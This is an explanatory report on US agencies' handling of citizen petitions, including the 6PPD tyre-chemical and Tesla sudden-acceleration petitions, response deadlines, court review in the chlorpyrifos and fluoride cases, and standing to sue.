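Tyre makers have used 6PPD for more than sixty years to stop rubber from degrading. As it protects the rubber, it turns into 6PPD-quinone, which rain washes off roads and into streams. In 2021 Zhenyu Tian and colleagues linked this compound to mass deaths of coho salmon that were about to spawn. The following year another team found that urban road runoff killed young coho, steelhead and Chinook salmon, but not sockeye.

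The Yurok, Port Gamble S'Klallam and Puyallup tribes asked EPA on 1 August 2023 to ban 6PPD in tyres. Earthjustice's *Citizen Petition under TSCA Section 21 to Prohibit 6PPD in Tires* (2023) cited laboratory and field evidence that stormwater in the Pacific Northwest had contained more 6PPD-quinone than the concentration that kills half the coho salmon in a laboratory test, and that a few hours' exposure could be lethal. EPA granted the petition on 2 November, three days after the deadline given in its letter of receipt (EPA, 2023).

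In its letter granting the petition, EPA (2023) agreed that the tribes had shown a lethal hazard and exposure to it, but found that the petition alone did not establish the need for a rule. No one had shown that tyres, rather than shoes, artificial turf or playgrounds, were the main source of the compound in the region's streams. The tribes had also said little about alternatives, beyond suggesting that a ban would encourage companies to invent them. EPA granted the petition because it chose to consider its own information as well and judged that the combined data suggested a link to tyres.

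EPA already knew about the hazard when the tribes petitioned. Its regional office in Seattle had helped pay for both salmon studies, and a senior working group on 6PPD-quinone had been meeting since November 2022. The tyre industry knew too. USTMA, the US tyre makers' association, had asked California in December 2020 to include 6PPD in its programme for safer products. The petition made EPA decide, in about three months, whether to move from studying the chemical to regulating it.

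EPA refused to commit to a timetable or an outcome, and progress since has been poor. It had promised an advance notice, which it issued in November 2024, and a rule requiring manufacturers to hand over their unpublished safety studies on 6PPD, which it issued in December 2024. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Extends TSCA Health and Safety Reporting Rule Deadline to 2027* (2026) lists 6PPD and 6PPD-quinone among the chemicals the rule covers.

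Companies were supposed to report on 6PPD by March 2025. EPA postponed the deadline to September 2025, then to May 2026, and then to 21 May 2027 in its *Reporting Deadline Extension for the Health and Safety Data Reporting Rule* (2026). Of the 47 comments on the last delay, 37 opposed it, and several warned that companies might discard old studies in the meantime. EPA answered that its record-keeping rules still applied. EPA is also considering changing what companies must report. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), that review grew out of settlement talks in an industry lawsuit against the rule.

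*EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes TSCA Rulemakings* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) lists no restriction on 6PPD among the planned chemical rules. Fishing groups have meanwhile sued Bridgestone, Michelin and other tyre makers. AFP's *Tire companies face US trial on additive said to kill salmon* (2026) reported that the trial opened in January 2026. According to Courthouse News, the judge had to decide whether the companies were breaking the Endangered Species Act by harming protected fish.

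### Red No. 3

The evidence against Red No. 3 was much older. In 1990 FDA ended the dye's use in cosmetics and in medicines applied to the skin, because high doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. It left the dye legal in food and in medicines that people swallow. In 2022 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, and several other organisations petitioned the agency to end those uses too. FDA announced on 15 January 2025 that it would, and gave food companies until January 2027 and drug companies until January 2028 to reformulate.

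FDA relied on two studies in which male rats developed cancer. In its view, the tumours came from a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, people typically consume far less of the dye than the rats did, and the available science did not support claims of a risk to human health. But the Delaney Clause, a provision of American law, forbids the agency to approve a colour additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Once FDA accepted the rat studies, it could not legally consider how large the human risk was.

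Whether the petitioners found a real hazard therefore depends on whether the test is the statute or the science. Under the statute, they were clearly right, and had been for decades. On FDA's reading of the science, they won a ban on something that probably does consumers no harm. Either way, they succeeded by holding the agency to a rule it had not enforced, rather than by discovering a danger.

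### Missed hazards and false alarms

Other petitioners have been wrong, as far as anyone can tell, including the one who linked rubber to autism and the one who blamed software for sudden acceleration in Toyotas. NHTSA also rejected a similar petition about Teslas, concluding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. In cases like these, the regulator had evidence against the claim or a better explanation of the same events, and didn't just find the petition's evidence too weak.

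A regulator can err by dismissing a true warning or by investigating a false one. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, because a regulator that demands stronger evidence will screen out some true warnings along with the false ones.

The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose an investigation would use resources worth *C* and, if the warning is true, would prevent harm worth *H*. Investigating is worthwhile if the probability that the warning is true exceeds *C*/*H*. For a fault that could kill many people, this threshold may be far below one half, so a regulator should expect many of its investigations to find nothing. However, *C* must include the value of the other work staff would have done, which can be large when a petition covers 53 species.

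Under the chemicals statute, as EPA reads it, petitioners must meet a much higher standard. In effect, a petitioner who wants a restriction must prove at the start what EPA normally establishes only after a long evaluation. The tribes' petition on 6PPD did not meet that standard on its own. Less sympathetic officials could probably have considered only what the tribes submitted and refused the petition, even though the compound is deadly to coho.

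Endangered species law spreads the burden over two stages. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *The Petition Process* describes a first finding, due within 90 days where practicable, on whether there is "substantial information" that protection may be warranted. The agency carries out a full review only if there is, and a second finding is due within a year of receiving the petition. The low initial standard lets through more false alarms, but the agency can reject them before it commits to protecting anything.

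A regulator is also more likely to discover that it investigated a false warning than that it dismissed a true one, because an investigation generally reveals that a false warning was false. After dismissing a true warning, a regulator often stops collecting evidence, and may learn of its mistake only if someone else keeps looking or if it returns to the subject for another reason.

EPA has returned to several subjects it once refused to act on. Two years after EPA denied the 2008 petition on formaldehyde in pressed wood, Congress enacted national limits modelled on California's. In December 2024 EPA found that formaldehyde presents an unreasonable risk to health. It later reworked some of the calculations, but in July 2026 it still planned to propose a rule.

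A denial may not address whether a substance is dangerous. When EPA refused in 2017 to order tests on a group of flame retardants, it considered only whether enough data already existed. In 2024 it found that one member of the group, TCEP, presents an unreasonable risk to health and the environment. The two decisions are compatible, since EPA may already have had enough data in 2017 to see that TCEP was harmful. Hansen also records that EPA denied two petitions, in 2018 and 2019, asking it to collect more information about asbestos, though neither denial implied that asbestos is safe.

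## Do response deadlines make agencies answer?

NHTSA has 120 days to answer a petition about vehicles and usually misses the deadline, while EPA has 90 days to answer a petition about chemicals and rarely leaves one unanswered. A likely explanation is that a chemical petitioner who hears nothing can go to court as though EPA had refused, while a vehicle petitioner can only wait or bring an ordinary lawsuit over the delay. Workload doesn't explain the difference, at least for petitions about particular products. EPA has decided about two chemical petitions a year since 2007, and NHTSA was receiving three or four defect petitions a year in the early 2010s.

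### Late answers on cars

The best figures on NHTSA's legal deadline come from an audit by the inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Transportation. NHTSA missed the 120-day deadline for 87.5% of the rulemaking petitions, which ask it to create or change federal vehicle safety standards, filed between March 2016 and December 2020. The auditors warned that the delays might put the agency in breach of federal regulations. NHTSA agreed with all six of their recommendations, which also covered its testing and its checks on imported cars.

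Defect petitions seem to fare about as badly. In the Associated Press's count, NHTSA was late on 12 of 15, or 80%. The sample is small and from an earlier period, but the time limit was the same, and there was no penalty for missing it then either.

Across the three agencies that Walters studied, half of the answered rulemaking petitions took more than 573 days, and the slowest took 3,805 days (over ten years). These figures cover only petitions that got an answer, so they understate how long petitioners typically wait. They are also weak evidence of a deadline's effect, because they combine NHTSA's petitions with those of CPSC, which only has to answer within a reasonable time.

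An agency can act quickly without a fixed deadline if it favors the request. Walters describes how a group of electric utilities petitioned EPA in May 2017 to revisit its rule on coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power plants. EPA granted the petition four months later, proposed a looser rule the following March and finalized the first changes in July 2018. The agency's new leadership was already loosening environmental rules. EPA's records showed that its waste office had taken no formal action on dozens of other petitions.

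### Targets that NHTSA sets for itself

NHTSA also has internal time targets for defect investigations. It aims to finish a preliminary evaluation, the first stage, in 120 days and an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage, in a year. The first target is easy to confuse with the legal deadline, which is also 120 days but covers the decision on whether to grant a petition. The internal targets apply later, once an investigation is open, and missing them breaks no law.

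In 2023 the inspector general's auditors reported on a sample of investigations from 2018 and 2019. According to Insurance Journal, 26 of the 27 had missed NHTSA's targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average and engineering analyses for 1,001. Most of these investigations probably didn't begin with a petition, since petitions are rare, but a successful petitioner might expect similar delays. A case that took the average time at both stages would last almost four and a half years, on top of the wait for the petition to be granted.

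NHTSA's deputy administrator, Sophie Shulman, replied that missing internal timelines did not show that the agency's safety work was inadequate. She said NHTSA does not wait for an investigation to close before making a manufacturer fix a defect. That is a reasonable defence of a slow investigation, because a manufacturer under investigation may well announce a recall before the agency finishes. It is a weaker defence of a slow answer to a petition, because until NHTSA grants the petition there may be no investigation, and the manufacturer is under much less pressure.

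Staff in the defects office told the auditors that they had too few resources and were overwhelmed by an unprecedented increase in correspondence. They also complained about management's decisions, layers of approval and document review, and the agency's dealings with manufacturers. The auditors also blamed ageing, unconnected databases. NHTSA wanted 26 more people for the office, which would help with the correspondence but would not remove the layers of approval.

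### The Tesla sudden acceleration petition

On 4 December 2026 NHTSA denied a petition that it had opened in June 2023, about an alleged fault that made Teslas accelerate by themselves. The dispute went back to December 2019, when Brian Sparks petitioned the agency to recall Teslas for sudden acceleration, without identifying a cause. NHTSA took 386 days to refuse. Its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) concluded that there was too little evidence to justify going further.

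In its refusal, NHTSA relied heavily on data recorded by the cars. It had examined records from 118 crashes, and in 97% of them the accelerator pedal had reached at least 85% of its travel. The agency also pointed to safeguards in the design. Each pedal has two independent sensors, and a separate processor, the pedal monitor, checks their signals and can cut power to the motor if it finds a mismatch. NHTSA concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

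Ronald Belt, of Plymouth, Minnesota, thought the recordings could be wrong. NHTSA already had an analysis of his from June 2020, when the first petition was pending (NHTSA, 2021). He set out a new theory in a technical paper that became the basis of the second petition, Belt's *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023).

Belt's theory concerned the inverter, which converts direct current from the battery into alternating current for the motor. The pedal sensors send voltages to a processor in the inverter, which converts them into numbers used to set how hard the motor pushes. He argued that a fault could raise these numbers when nobody was touching the pedal. The car would then accelerate and record that the driver had pressed the pedal, so investigators could not use the recordings to tell a driver's mistake from a faulty circuit. He said the pedal monitor would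 not catch the fault either. He proposed that brief, heavy demands for current on the car's 12-volt system triggered it. InsideEVs' *NHTSA Investigating Tesla Unintended Acceleration Once Again* explains that such demands could come from an accessory that suddenly needs extra power.

Belt had no access to Tesla's designs. He relied on hobbyists who wanted to reuse motors from scrapped Teslas, especially Damien Maguire, an Irish engineer who had traced the signals on the processor's 176 pins and published his findings. This information was enough for Belt to build a detailed theory, but to show that the fault had occurred in real crashes, he would have needed data that Tesla and NHTSA were much better placed to get.

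NHTSA opened the petition on 29 June 2023 (NHTSA, 2023), so the legal limit of 120 days expired no later than 27 October that year. The agency decided 1,254 days after opening it, more than ten times the limit. In that time, its estimate of the number of cars covered grew from 1.8 million to 2.2 million.

In its closing document, the agency said it had found "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis with reports of sudden unintended acceleration". It judged driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, to be the likely cause. According to AutoSpies' *Feds Slam The Door On Tesla Sudden Acceleration Claims* (2026), the document lists 336 complaints, including 250 crashes or fires, 94 injuries and three deaths. It is not yet clear why NHTSA rejected the theory about the 12-volt system, because it has not published its full reasons in the Federal Register. It has until 18 January 2027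 to do so.

Some of the delay is understandable. Lee-Jones (2026), in *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, reports that the agency considered extra material submitted up to mid-2025, along with consumer complaints and information it had requested from Tesla. But the deadline had passed well over a year before that, and NHTSA then took roughly another year and a half to decide.

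The agency also seems to have done more than the law required, which was only to decide whether to start a proceeding. It asked Tesla for information and tried to match Belt's theory to hundreds of incidents, doing much of the work of an investigation before deciding whether to open one. In a sense Belt got the scrutiny he wanted, although any count of outcomes will list his petition as a denial. If he had been right, the fault would have stayed in the cars for three extra years while NHTSA decided whether to investigate.

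A related petition took almost as long. Costas Lakafossis argued that Tesla's controls, which differ from those of petrol cars, made drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA received his petition on 21 March 2023 and denied it three years later (NHTSA, 2026). His petition's case number is DP23-001 and Belt's is DP23-002, which suggests that they were the first two defect petitions the agency opened that year. A large number of new petitions therefore can't explain the delay, though the agency's other work might.

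An agency can also answer a petition by moving the subject into a slower procedure. In November 2025 NHTSA received a petition from Kevin Clouse about the mechanical door release in the 2022 Tesla Model 3, which he said was hard to find in an emergency. The agency denied his request for a defect investigation but began a related rulemaking, which it considered the best way to deal with the issue. The agency may well be right, since a rule could cover every manufacturer. But the 120-day limit applies only to the decision on the petition, and a rulemaking can take many years.

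### Ninety days for a chemical

On 11 February 2025 community and environmental groups asked EPA to ban hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, from oil refining. EPA refused on 12 May, 90 days later. It granted the tribes' petition on the tyre chemical 6PPD three days late. In both cases the deadline seems to have largely determined when EPA decided.

A short deadline could push an agency towards refusing. Chemical petitioners have to show that a rule is necessary, so an official who is short of time can refuse because of a gap in the evidence without deciding whether the chemical is dangerous. Granting a petition commits the agency to start work that it may not have planned or budgeted for. The hydrogen fluoride refusal is consistent with this explanation, but we can't tell from one case whether the deadline was the cause. The new administration was reconsidering several chemical rules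 at the time and might have refused even if it had a year to decide.

EPA's wider record gives the theory only limited support. EPA doesn't grant a noticeably smaller share of petitions than Walters's three agencies, as it probably would if the 90-day limit were turning many likely grants into refusals. The comparison is imperfect because the agencies receive different kinds of petition. The limit seems mostly to lead EPA to refuse petitions it would otherwise have left unanswered.

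For a petitioner, a refusal is usually better than silence. It comes with published reasons that other experts can check, and someone who petitions about a chemical can challenge it in court. The groups behind the hydrogen fluoride petition had sued by early July 2025, less than five months after filing it, while Belt waited almost three and a half years for any answer.

The 90-day limit covers only the first decision, so EPA can also meet the deadline by granting a petition and then moving slowly, as it has on 6PPD.

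The threat of a lawsuit also depends on whether the petitioner is willing to sue. The American Chemistry Council asked EPA on 27 May 2025 to reconsider its rule on trichloroethylene, so the agency's 90 days to respond ended on 25 August. The council withdrew the petition in September, apparently without receiving a decision. It may have seen little point in suing an agency that was already revisiting other chemical rules. In the same months, the Center for Environmental Accountability withdrew a petition on how EPA evaluates chemical risks. The agency had already been planning to propose a new rule on that subject.

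### What makes a deadline bind

The contrast between cars and chemicals suggests that a consequence for missing the deadline matters most. It doesn't have to be a fine. Under the chemicals statute, silence counts as a refusal after the deadline, so the agency gains little by waiting. The law also has to require a decision by the deadline, which the FDA's 180-day limit does not.

Endangered species law also combines deadlines with a right to sue. In *Maintaining the integrity of democratic principles with Congressional remedies*, Henschen and McLauchlan (2020) assembled 12 years of Fish and Wildlife Service responses to 127 petitions to add animals to the protected list or remove them from it. They ask whether this arrangement makes the agency more accountable and responsive, and consider what else Congress could do. The agency's complaints are good evidence that the threat of a lawsuit is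 effective. It would have had little reason to ask Congress in 2011 to cap its spending on petitions if it could have safely ignored the deadlines.

Those complaints also point to the main drawback of deadlines. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell pointed out in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that a deadline for one task can draw an agency's effort away from tasks without one. This is useful if the agency was neglecting petitions in favour of less important work, but harmful if answering petitions about minor problems takes staff away from investigating a serious one.

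An enforceable deadline needs enough staff to meet it. Suppose a technical review takes 400 working days of staff time. A limit of 120 calendar days allows about 85 working days, so the agency would need roughly five people working full-time on that petition. If the defects office has no one to spare, it must take those five off other investigations. The agency could instead do a shallower review, but then the easiest outcome would be to refuse the petition.

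Extra staff cannot shorten every step, though. An agency that asks a manufacturer for data has to wait for the reply, then may need to test parts or examine crash records. It can realistically decide within three or four months whether a warning deserves a closer look, but it often needs longer to determine whether the warning is true. Endangered species law sets a separate deadline for each of these questions. Under a similar arrangement, NHTSA could have decided in 2023 whether Belt's theory was plausible enough to investigate, then asked Tesla for its data.

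## What can a court do when an agency refuses or stalls?

American courts usually make an agency answer a petition eventually and sometimes make it reconsider a refusal to write a rule, but they almost never make it open an investigation. Petitioners can get much more under the chemicals statute, which lets a judge weigh the evidence afresh and order EPA to act. Courts have used that power only once to make EPA begin restricting a chemical, in a case about fluoride in drinking water, and an appeals court overturned that order in May 2026.

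### Refusals to investigate

The main rule comes from *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Death row prisoners had asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose, and the FDA refused. An agency has to consider whether someone broke the law, whether it would win the case, and whether its staff have more important work. The Court thought judges were poorly equipped to review those choices, and compared them to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

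Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must enforce. The Court also left open what should happen if an agency wrongly believes it has no power to act, or adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties.

The federal appeals court in Washington has declined to make an exception for vehicle petitions, even though Congress requires NHTSA to decide each one and publish its reasons for a refusal. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole*, a consumer group challenged NHTSA's refusal to reopen an investigation into Ford cars that could slip from park into reverse. The court ruled in 1987 that it could review the refusal, but it reversed itself a year later. NHTSA's regulations let the agency consider its resources and priorities, so the judges had no legal standard against which to test the decision. Ronald Belt would face the same obstacle if he sued over NHTSA's denial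 of his Tesla petition.

People who petition the NRC have done no better. On the same day as *Chaney*, the Supreme Court decided which courts should hear challenges to the NRC's refusals, but did not say whether those courts could review them. Appeals courts have since held that they generally cannot. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the environmental group Riverkeeper asked the NRC to shut the Indian Point plant north of New York City until it was better protected. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that it had no power to review the NRC's refusal. The NRC had ordered plants to tighten security, and it is hard to argue that an agency has abandoned its duties when it has done something about the problem.

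### Refusals to make a rule

Courts treat a refusal to make a rule differently from a refusal to enforce one. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003, saying it lacked the authority and that regulating would be unwise even if it had it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that judges can review such refusals, though they must be highly deferential. The Court reasoned that agencies refuse rulemaking petitions less often than they decline to enforce, and that these refusals more often depend on questions of law.

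The Court found that EPA did have the authority, and that its policy reasons were irrelevant to the statute's question of whether the gases endangered health or welfare. EPA had to decide again using reasons the statute allowed, but the Court did not order it to regulate. In December 2009, EPA found that the gases were a danger. Petitioners had waited ten years for that finding, and EPA still had to write a rule.

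New evidence can help a petitioner challenge a refusal. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), campaigners had asked the Department of Agriculture to tighten its rules on chains and other devices that trainers put on show horses' legs. A study the department had commissioned suggested that devices it allowed were injuring the animals. The department refused with a very brief explanation, and the appeals court in Washington sent the decision back because the explanation did not address the study.

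Suppose NHTSA turns down the engineer who found a steering fault in one model of car. If she asked for an investigation, she has practically no case. If she asked for a safety standard covering all electric power steering, a court could review the refusal, but her evidence concerns only one model, which makes a general standard harder to justify. A judge would probably also accept a refusal based on NHTSA's other priorities, if the agency explained them and the statute let it consider them.

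Both rules still apply, but the Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute (*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, 2024). This could help petitioners when an agency refuses because it says it lacks authority, as EPA once did over lead ammunition, but it does little when the agency refuses for lack of staff.

### When delay becomes unlawful

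An agency that never answers makes no decision for a court to review. The Administrative Procedure Act therefore also lets courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". Most courts use a test from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually called *TRAC*, in which consumer groups complained that the communications regulator had spent years without deciding whether telephone customers were owed refunds. The appeals court in Washington listed six considerations:

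- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable set by Congress may show what is reasonable.
- Delay is harder to excuse when it affects health and welfare than when it affects only money.
- The court should consider what other work the agency would have to postpone.
- It should also consider whom the delay harms, and how much.
- It does not have to find that the agency acted in bad faith.

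The court kept the case open and made the regulator say when it expected to finish, but it did not order an immediate decision on the refunds.

The fourth consideration causes petitioners the most trouble. In 1991 Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic medicines, complained to the same court that the FDA was taking far longer than the 180 days Congress allowed for deciding its applications. The judges agreed that the FDA was breaking the law but refused to order it to hurry, because moving Barr to the front of the queue would only have pushed other companies back. Some courts are stricter with agencies. The federal appeals court in Denver ruled in 1999 that judges must order an agency to act when it misses a firm deadline set by Congress.

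Belt could have made a respectable case under the *TRAC* test, since NHTSA was long past its deadline and the fault he alleged could have killed people. NHTSA could have answered that it had more urgent defects to investigate. But even if Belt had won, the court could only have ordered NHTSA to make a decision, and he would probably have received the same denial sooner.

### Chlorpyrifos

Two environmental groups petitioned EPA in September 2007 to end the use of the insecticide chlorpyrifos on food crops, mainly because of evidence that it could harm children's developing brains. Formally, they asked EPA to revoke the insecticide's "tolerances", the legal limits on how much of it may remain on food. Farmers cannot lawfully sell food with residues of a pesticide that has no tolerance.

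The groups went to court several times over the delay. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to intervene because EPA had given it a timetable, which EPA then failed to keep. In August 2015 the court applied the *TRAC* test, found the delay egregious and gave EPA until 31 October to respond. On 30 October EPA proposed to revoke all the tolerances.

EPA still had to make the proposal final, and a new administration took office before the court's next deadline. In March 2017 EPA denied the petition, saying that the science was unresolved. The groups had to file formal objections before they could challenge the denial itself, and EPA ruled on those objections only after another court order. It rejected them in July 2019, almost 12 years after the petition.

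The Ninth Circuit could now consider whether EPA's decision was lawful, and the petitioners had an unusually helpful statute. EPA may leave a tolerance in place only if it finds that the tolerance is safe. It had not made that finding for chlorpyrifos, so it could not keep the tolerances while it kept studying the question. In April 2021 the court ordered EPA to issue a final rule within 60 days of the judgment taking effect, either revoking the tolerances or changing them to levels the agency could find safe. That August, EPA revoked them all.

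Sugar beet growers and other farm groups then sued in a different appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, which threw out the ban in November 2023. EPA staff had identified 11 crops on which farmers might be able to keep using the chemical safely, and the court held that the agency had not properly considered a partial ban. The Ninth Circuit's short deadline may have contributed to this mistake, since revoking everything was quicker than working out which uses to keep.

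EPA restored the tolerances in early 2024, and they stay in force until it completes a new rule. In December 2024 it proposed to revoke them for everything except the 11 crops. Petitioners had won several orders over 17 years, but the proposal offered only part of what they had requested.

### Fluoride and de novo review

The chlorpyrifos petitioners relied heavily on EPA's own scientific findings. Under section 21 of the chemicals statute, petitioners can instead ask a judge to make new findings. In 2016, organisations and individuals petitioned EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water, arguing that it harms the brain. American water systems have added fluoride since 1945 to prevent tooth decay, and the government recommends 0.7 milligrams per litre. EPA denied the petition in 2017, and the petitioners sued in a federal district court in California.

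Judge Edward Chen held the first trial in June 2020. The National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, was still working on a review of fluoride research, and both sides had agreed not to present it. Chen wanted to see the review anyway, so he put the case on hold for about a year and a half. When both sides then asked him to decide on the evidence from the first trial, he declined.

The petitioners could have started again with a new petition containing the latest studies. That would have taken more time and money than they had, according to *Further Proceedings Postponed After Fluoride Trial's Second Week*, an account by their lawyer's firm, Waters Kraus Paul & Siegel. The lawyer, Michael Connett, called bringing the existing case to trial a "massive undertaking".

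After a second trial in 2024, Judge Chen ruled in September that fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre poses an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ, and he ordered EPA to begin making a rule. The order was the first of its kind, according to *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, an analysis by Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises the chemicals industry.

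The judge relied heavily on the finished federal review, which linked lower IQ to fluoride levels above 1.5 milligrams per litre. The review called for more research on the lower levels typical of American water. To assess those levels, Judge Chen applied a safety margin. EPA normally wants exposure kept to a tenth or less of the level known to cause harm, because some people are more sensitive than others. If harm began at 1.5 milligrams per litre, a tenfold margin would put the limit at 0.15, far below what water systems add. This reasoning can show that a risk is unreasonable without showing that 0.7 milligrams per litre has harmed anyone.

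### Why the order fell

EPA appealed, and it continued the appeal under the second Trump administration even though the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long criticized fluoridation. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the agency argued for reversal on legal grounds and did not ask the appeals court to review the judge's scientific findings.

On 21 May 2026, the three judges unanimously vacated (cancelled) the order, although the headline of Borst (2026), *EPA's bid to toss fluoride ruling faces judges' skepticism*, had suggested that the March hearing went badly for the government. In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit relied on the "party presentation principle", under which the two sides choose the issues and evidence and the judge acts as a neutral referee. Judge Chen had refused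 to rule on the first trial and had insisted on a study that both sides had agreed to leave out. In effect, he had built his own case, which the court called "commandeering".

Petitioners argued that the principle stops judges only from raising new legal issues. The appeals court disagreed and applied it to facts as well. The court considered this objection even though EPA had not raised it in the district court. It overturned the petitioners' win because of a decision they had asked the district judge not to make.

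The Ninth Circuit held only that the judge could use new evidence from the first trial, because both sides had introduced some. It did not decide whether fluoridated water is dangerous. It also did not settle whether petitioners can use evidence that was not in their petition, the legal question that matters most to future petitioners. EPA again argued that they cannot, complaining in its July 2025 brief, quoted by the National Law Review, that the judge had relied on "voluminous evidence that did not even exist" when the agency denied the petition.

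For now, a petitioner would be wise to put everything available into the petition, but that helps little when a case lasts years and researchers keep publishing. Connett told Courthouse News that the evidence from 2020 is "now stale", yet Judge Chen must decide the case again using only that evidence. De novo review was supposed to let the court look beyond an incomplete agency file, but the trial record he must use is also incomplete. The decision does not set a precedent, although Beveridge & Diamond expect it to influence later cases.

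The petitioners have considered going to the Supreme Court. In Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), dated 4 August, Connett asked for more time, partly because he was waiting for the Ninth Circuit to clarify part of its decision. Justice Elena Kagan extended the deadline to 18 October, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). It is unclear whether the petitioners filed by then.

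Natural News' *Appeals court reversal on fluoride ruling faces rehearing challenge* (2026) reported that petitioners asked the Ninth Circuit on 12 November to reconsider its reversal. The report needs confirmation because Natural News has a long record of publishing false health claims and the ordinary 45-day limit for such a request had expired in July. A request that late would have required an extension or a new ruling from the court.

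### Who has standing to sue

Any person can petition EPA about a chemical, but not everyone can sue if EPA refuses. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so even an expert on the danger needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that the defendant's conduct caused and the court could remedy.

The Supreme Court applied this strictly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations that oppose abortion had challenged the FDA's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The Court ruled unanimously that they had no standing, because they did not prescribe or use the drug and could not show that the FDA's decisions had injured them. The associations also pointed to the money they had spent on studies and on petitions to the agency, but the Court held that such spending does not create standing.

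This is a serious obstacle for outside experts, who often have no personal connection to the product. The engineer who tested a dozen cars might have no standing in court if she does not own one. Experts usually solve this by joining with someone the hazard affects, such as an owner of the car, or with a group that has an affected person among its members.

In the fluoride case, standing depends on a single plaintiff, and EPA says that this person's tap water naturally contains fluoride. According to Beveridge & Diamond, EPA argues that the natural level is already above the one the judge found harmful. If so, a ban on adding fluoride would not remedy the injury, and the court would have to dismiss the case without deciding whether fluoride is safe. The Ninth Circuit also sent this question back to Judge Chen, so after ten years and two trials, the petitioners still do not know whether they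 had the right to sue.

### Is the leverage worth the cost?

The 2024 order seems to have changed what EPA did, even though EPA never had to obey it. The agency's next regular review was not due until 2030, but it began reviewing the science on fluoride in 2025 and published a plan for that review in January 2026. The American Dental Association, which supports fluoridation, said the ruling was one reason EPA had moved faster, according to ADA News' *ADA calls for deliberative approach in EPA fluoride review*.

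Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, and by May 2026 ten other states were considering bills. Four state legislatures rejected bans. The ruling's effect is hard to separate from Kennedy's. *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* (Borst, 2026) attributed the changes in the states largely to Kennedy and his political movement. A court order probably achieves more when people in power already want the same thing.

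In December 2025 the petitioners asked for $9.5 million in lawyers' fees, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *Anti-Fluoride Win Merits $9.5M In Fees From EPA, Judge Told*. They based the request on their 2024 victory, which no longer stands. Few scientists or small charities could take that financial risk, so in practice it is mostly groups with rich backers, or with lawyers willing to wait for payment, that can use the right to a fresh hearing.

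A final victory would not guarantee a ban either. The Ninth Circuit did not say what EPA must do when a judge orders it to "initiate a proceeding". Beveridge & Diamond think EPA might try to move the matter to its water office, which works under a different law.

Critics also object to a judge deciding a contested scientific question. The dental association complained that Judge Chen left out the health benefits of fluoride when he judged whether the risk was unreasonable. He treated them as a "nonrisk factor", which the statute excludes. *ADA files amicus brief supporting EPA's appeal of fluoride court order*, in ADA News, reports that the association argued that preventing disease is part of assessing risk, and that poor people suffer most from tooth decay. This is a serious objection, because anyone deciding whether to fluoridate water would want to know about both the risks and the benefits.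 But the statute lets EPA weigh a chemical's benefits later, when it chooses how to restrict the chemical.

Industry lawyers were concerned instead that the case offered a way around the long assessments EPA normally completes before it restricts a chemical (Law360, *Fluoride Ruling Charts Path To Bypass EPA Risk Evaluations*, 2024). Bypassing those assessments is the main attraction for a petitioner who thinks the agency is avoiding a subject. Another advantage of a trial over an agency's internal review is that each side can question the other's experts in public. However, the judge considers one chemical at a time and has no scientific staff. And because EPA did not contest the science on appeal, no higher court has checked Judge Chen's reasoning about safety margins.

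Courts have a stronger basis for intervening when a petitioner asks an agency to collect information. Judge Chen also heard a challenge to EPA's refusals of the 2018 and 2019 petitions on asbestos reporting. In December 2020 he ruled that EPA had acted unreasonably in leaving gaps in what companies had to report, and he did not need to decide how dangerous asbestos is to reach that ruling. EPA settled the following year. In July 2023, less than five years after the first petition, it issued a rule requiring companies to report how they had used asbestos.

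## Do petition channels limit industry influence or serve it?

Businesses file most of the American rulemaking petitions that researchers have traced, and they win more often than other petitioners, but agencies still refuse or ignore most of their requests. In the clearest misuse, makers of brand-name drugs have petitioned the FDA in ways that could delay cheaper rivals. These companies could profit even from a rejected petition if the FDA took long enough to decide.

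### The case for each prediction

Optimists expect petitions to weaken regulatory capture, because an agency can no longer protect an industry just by ignoring a subject. Walters notes that *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the climate change case, encouraged this view.

Pessimists expect companies to use petitions most, since companies have the most at stake in each decision. Business already dominates other stages of rulemaking. Walters cites a study of EPA's rules on hazardous air pollutants, which found that businesses sent 81% of the comments. Before EPA proposed the rules, businesses had contacted the agency informally at least 170 times as often as public interest groups had.

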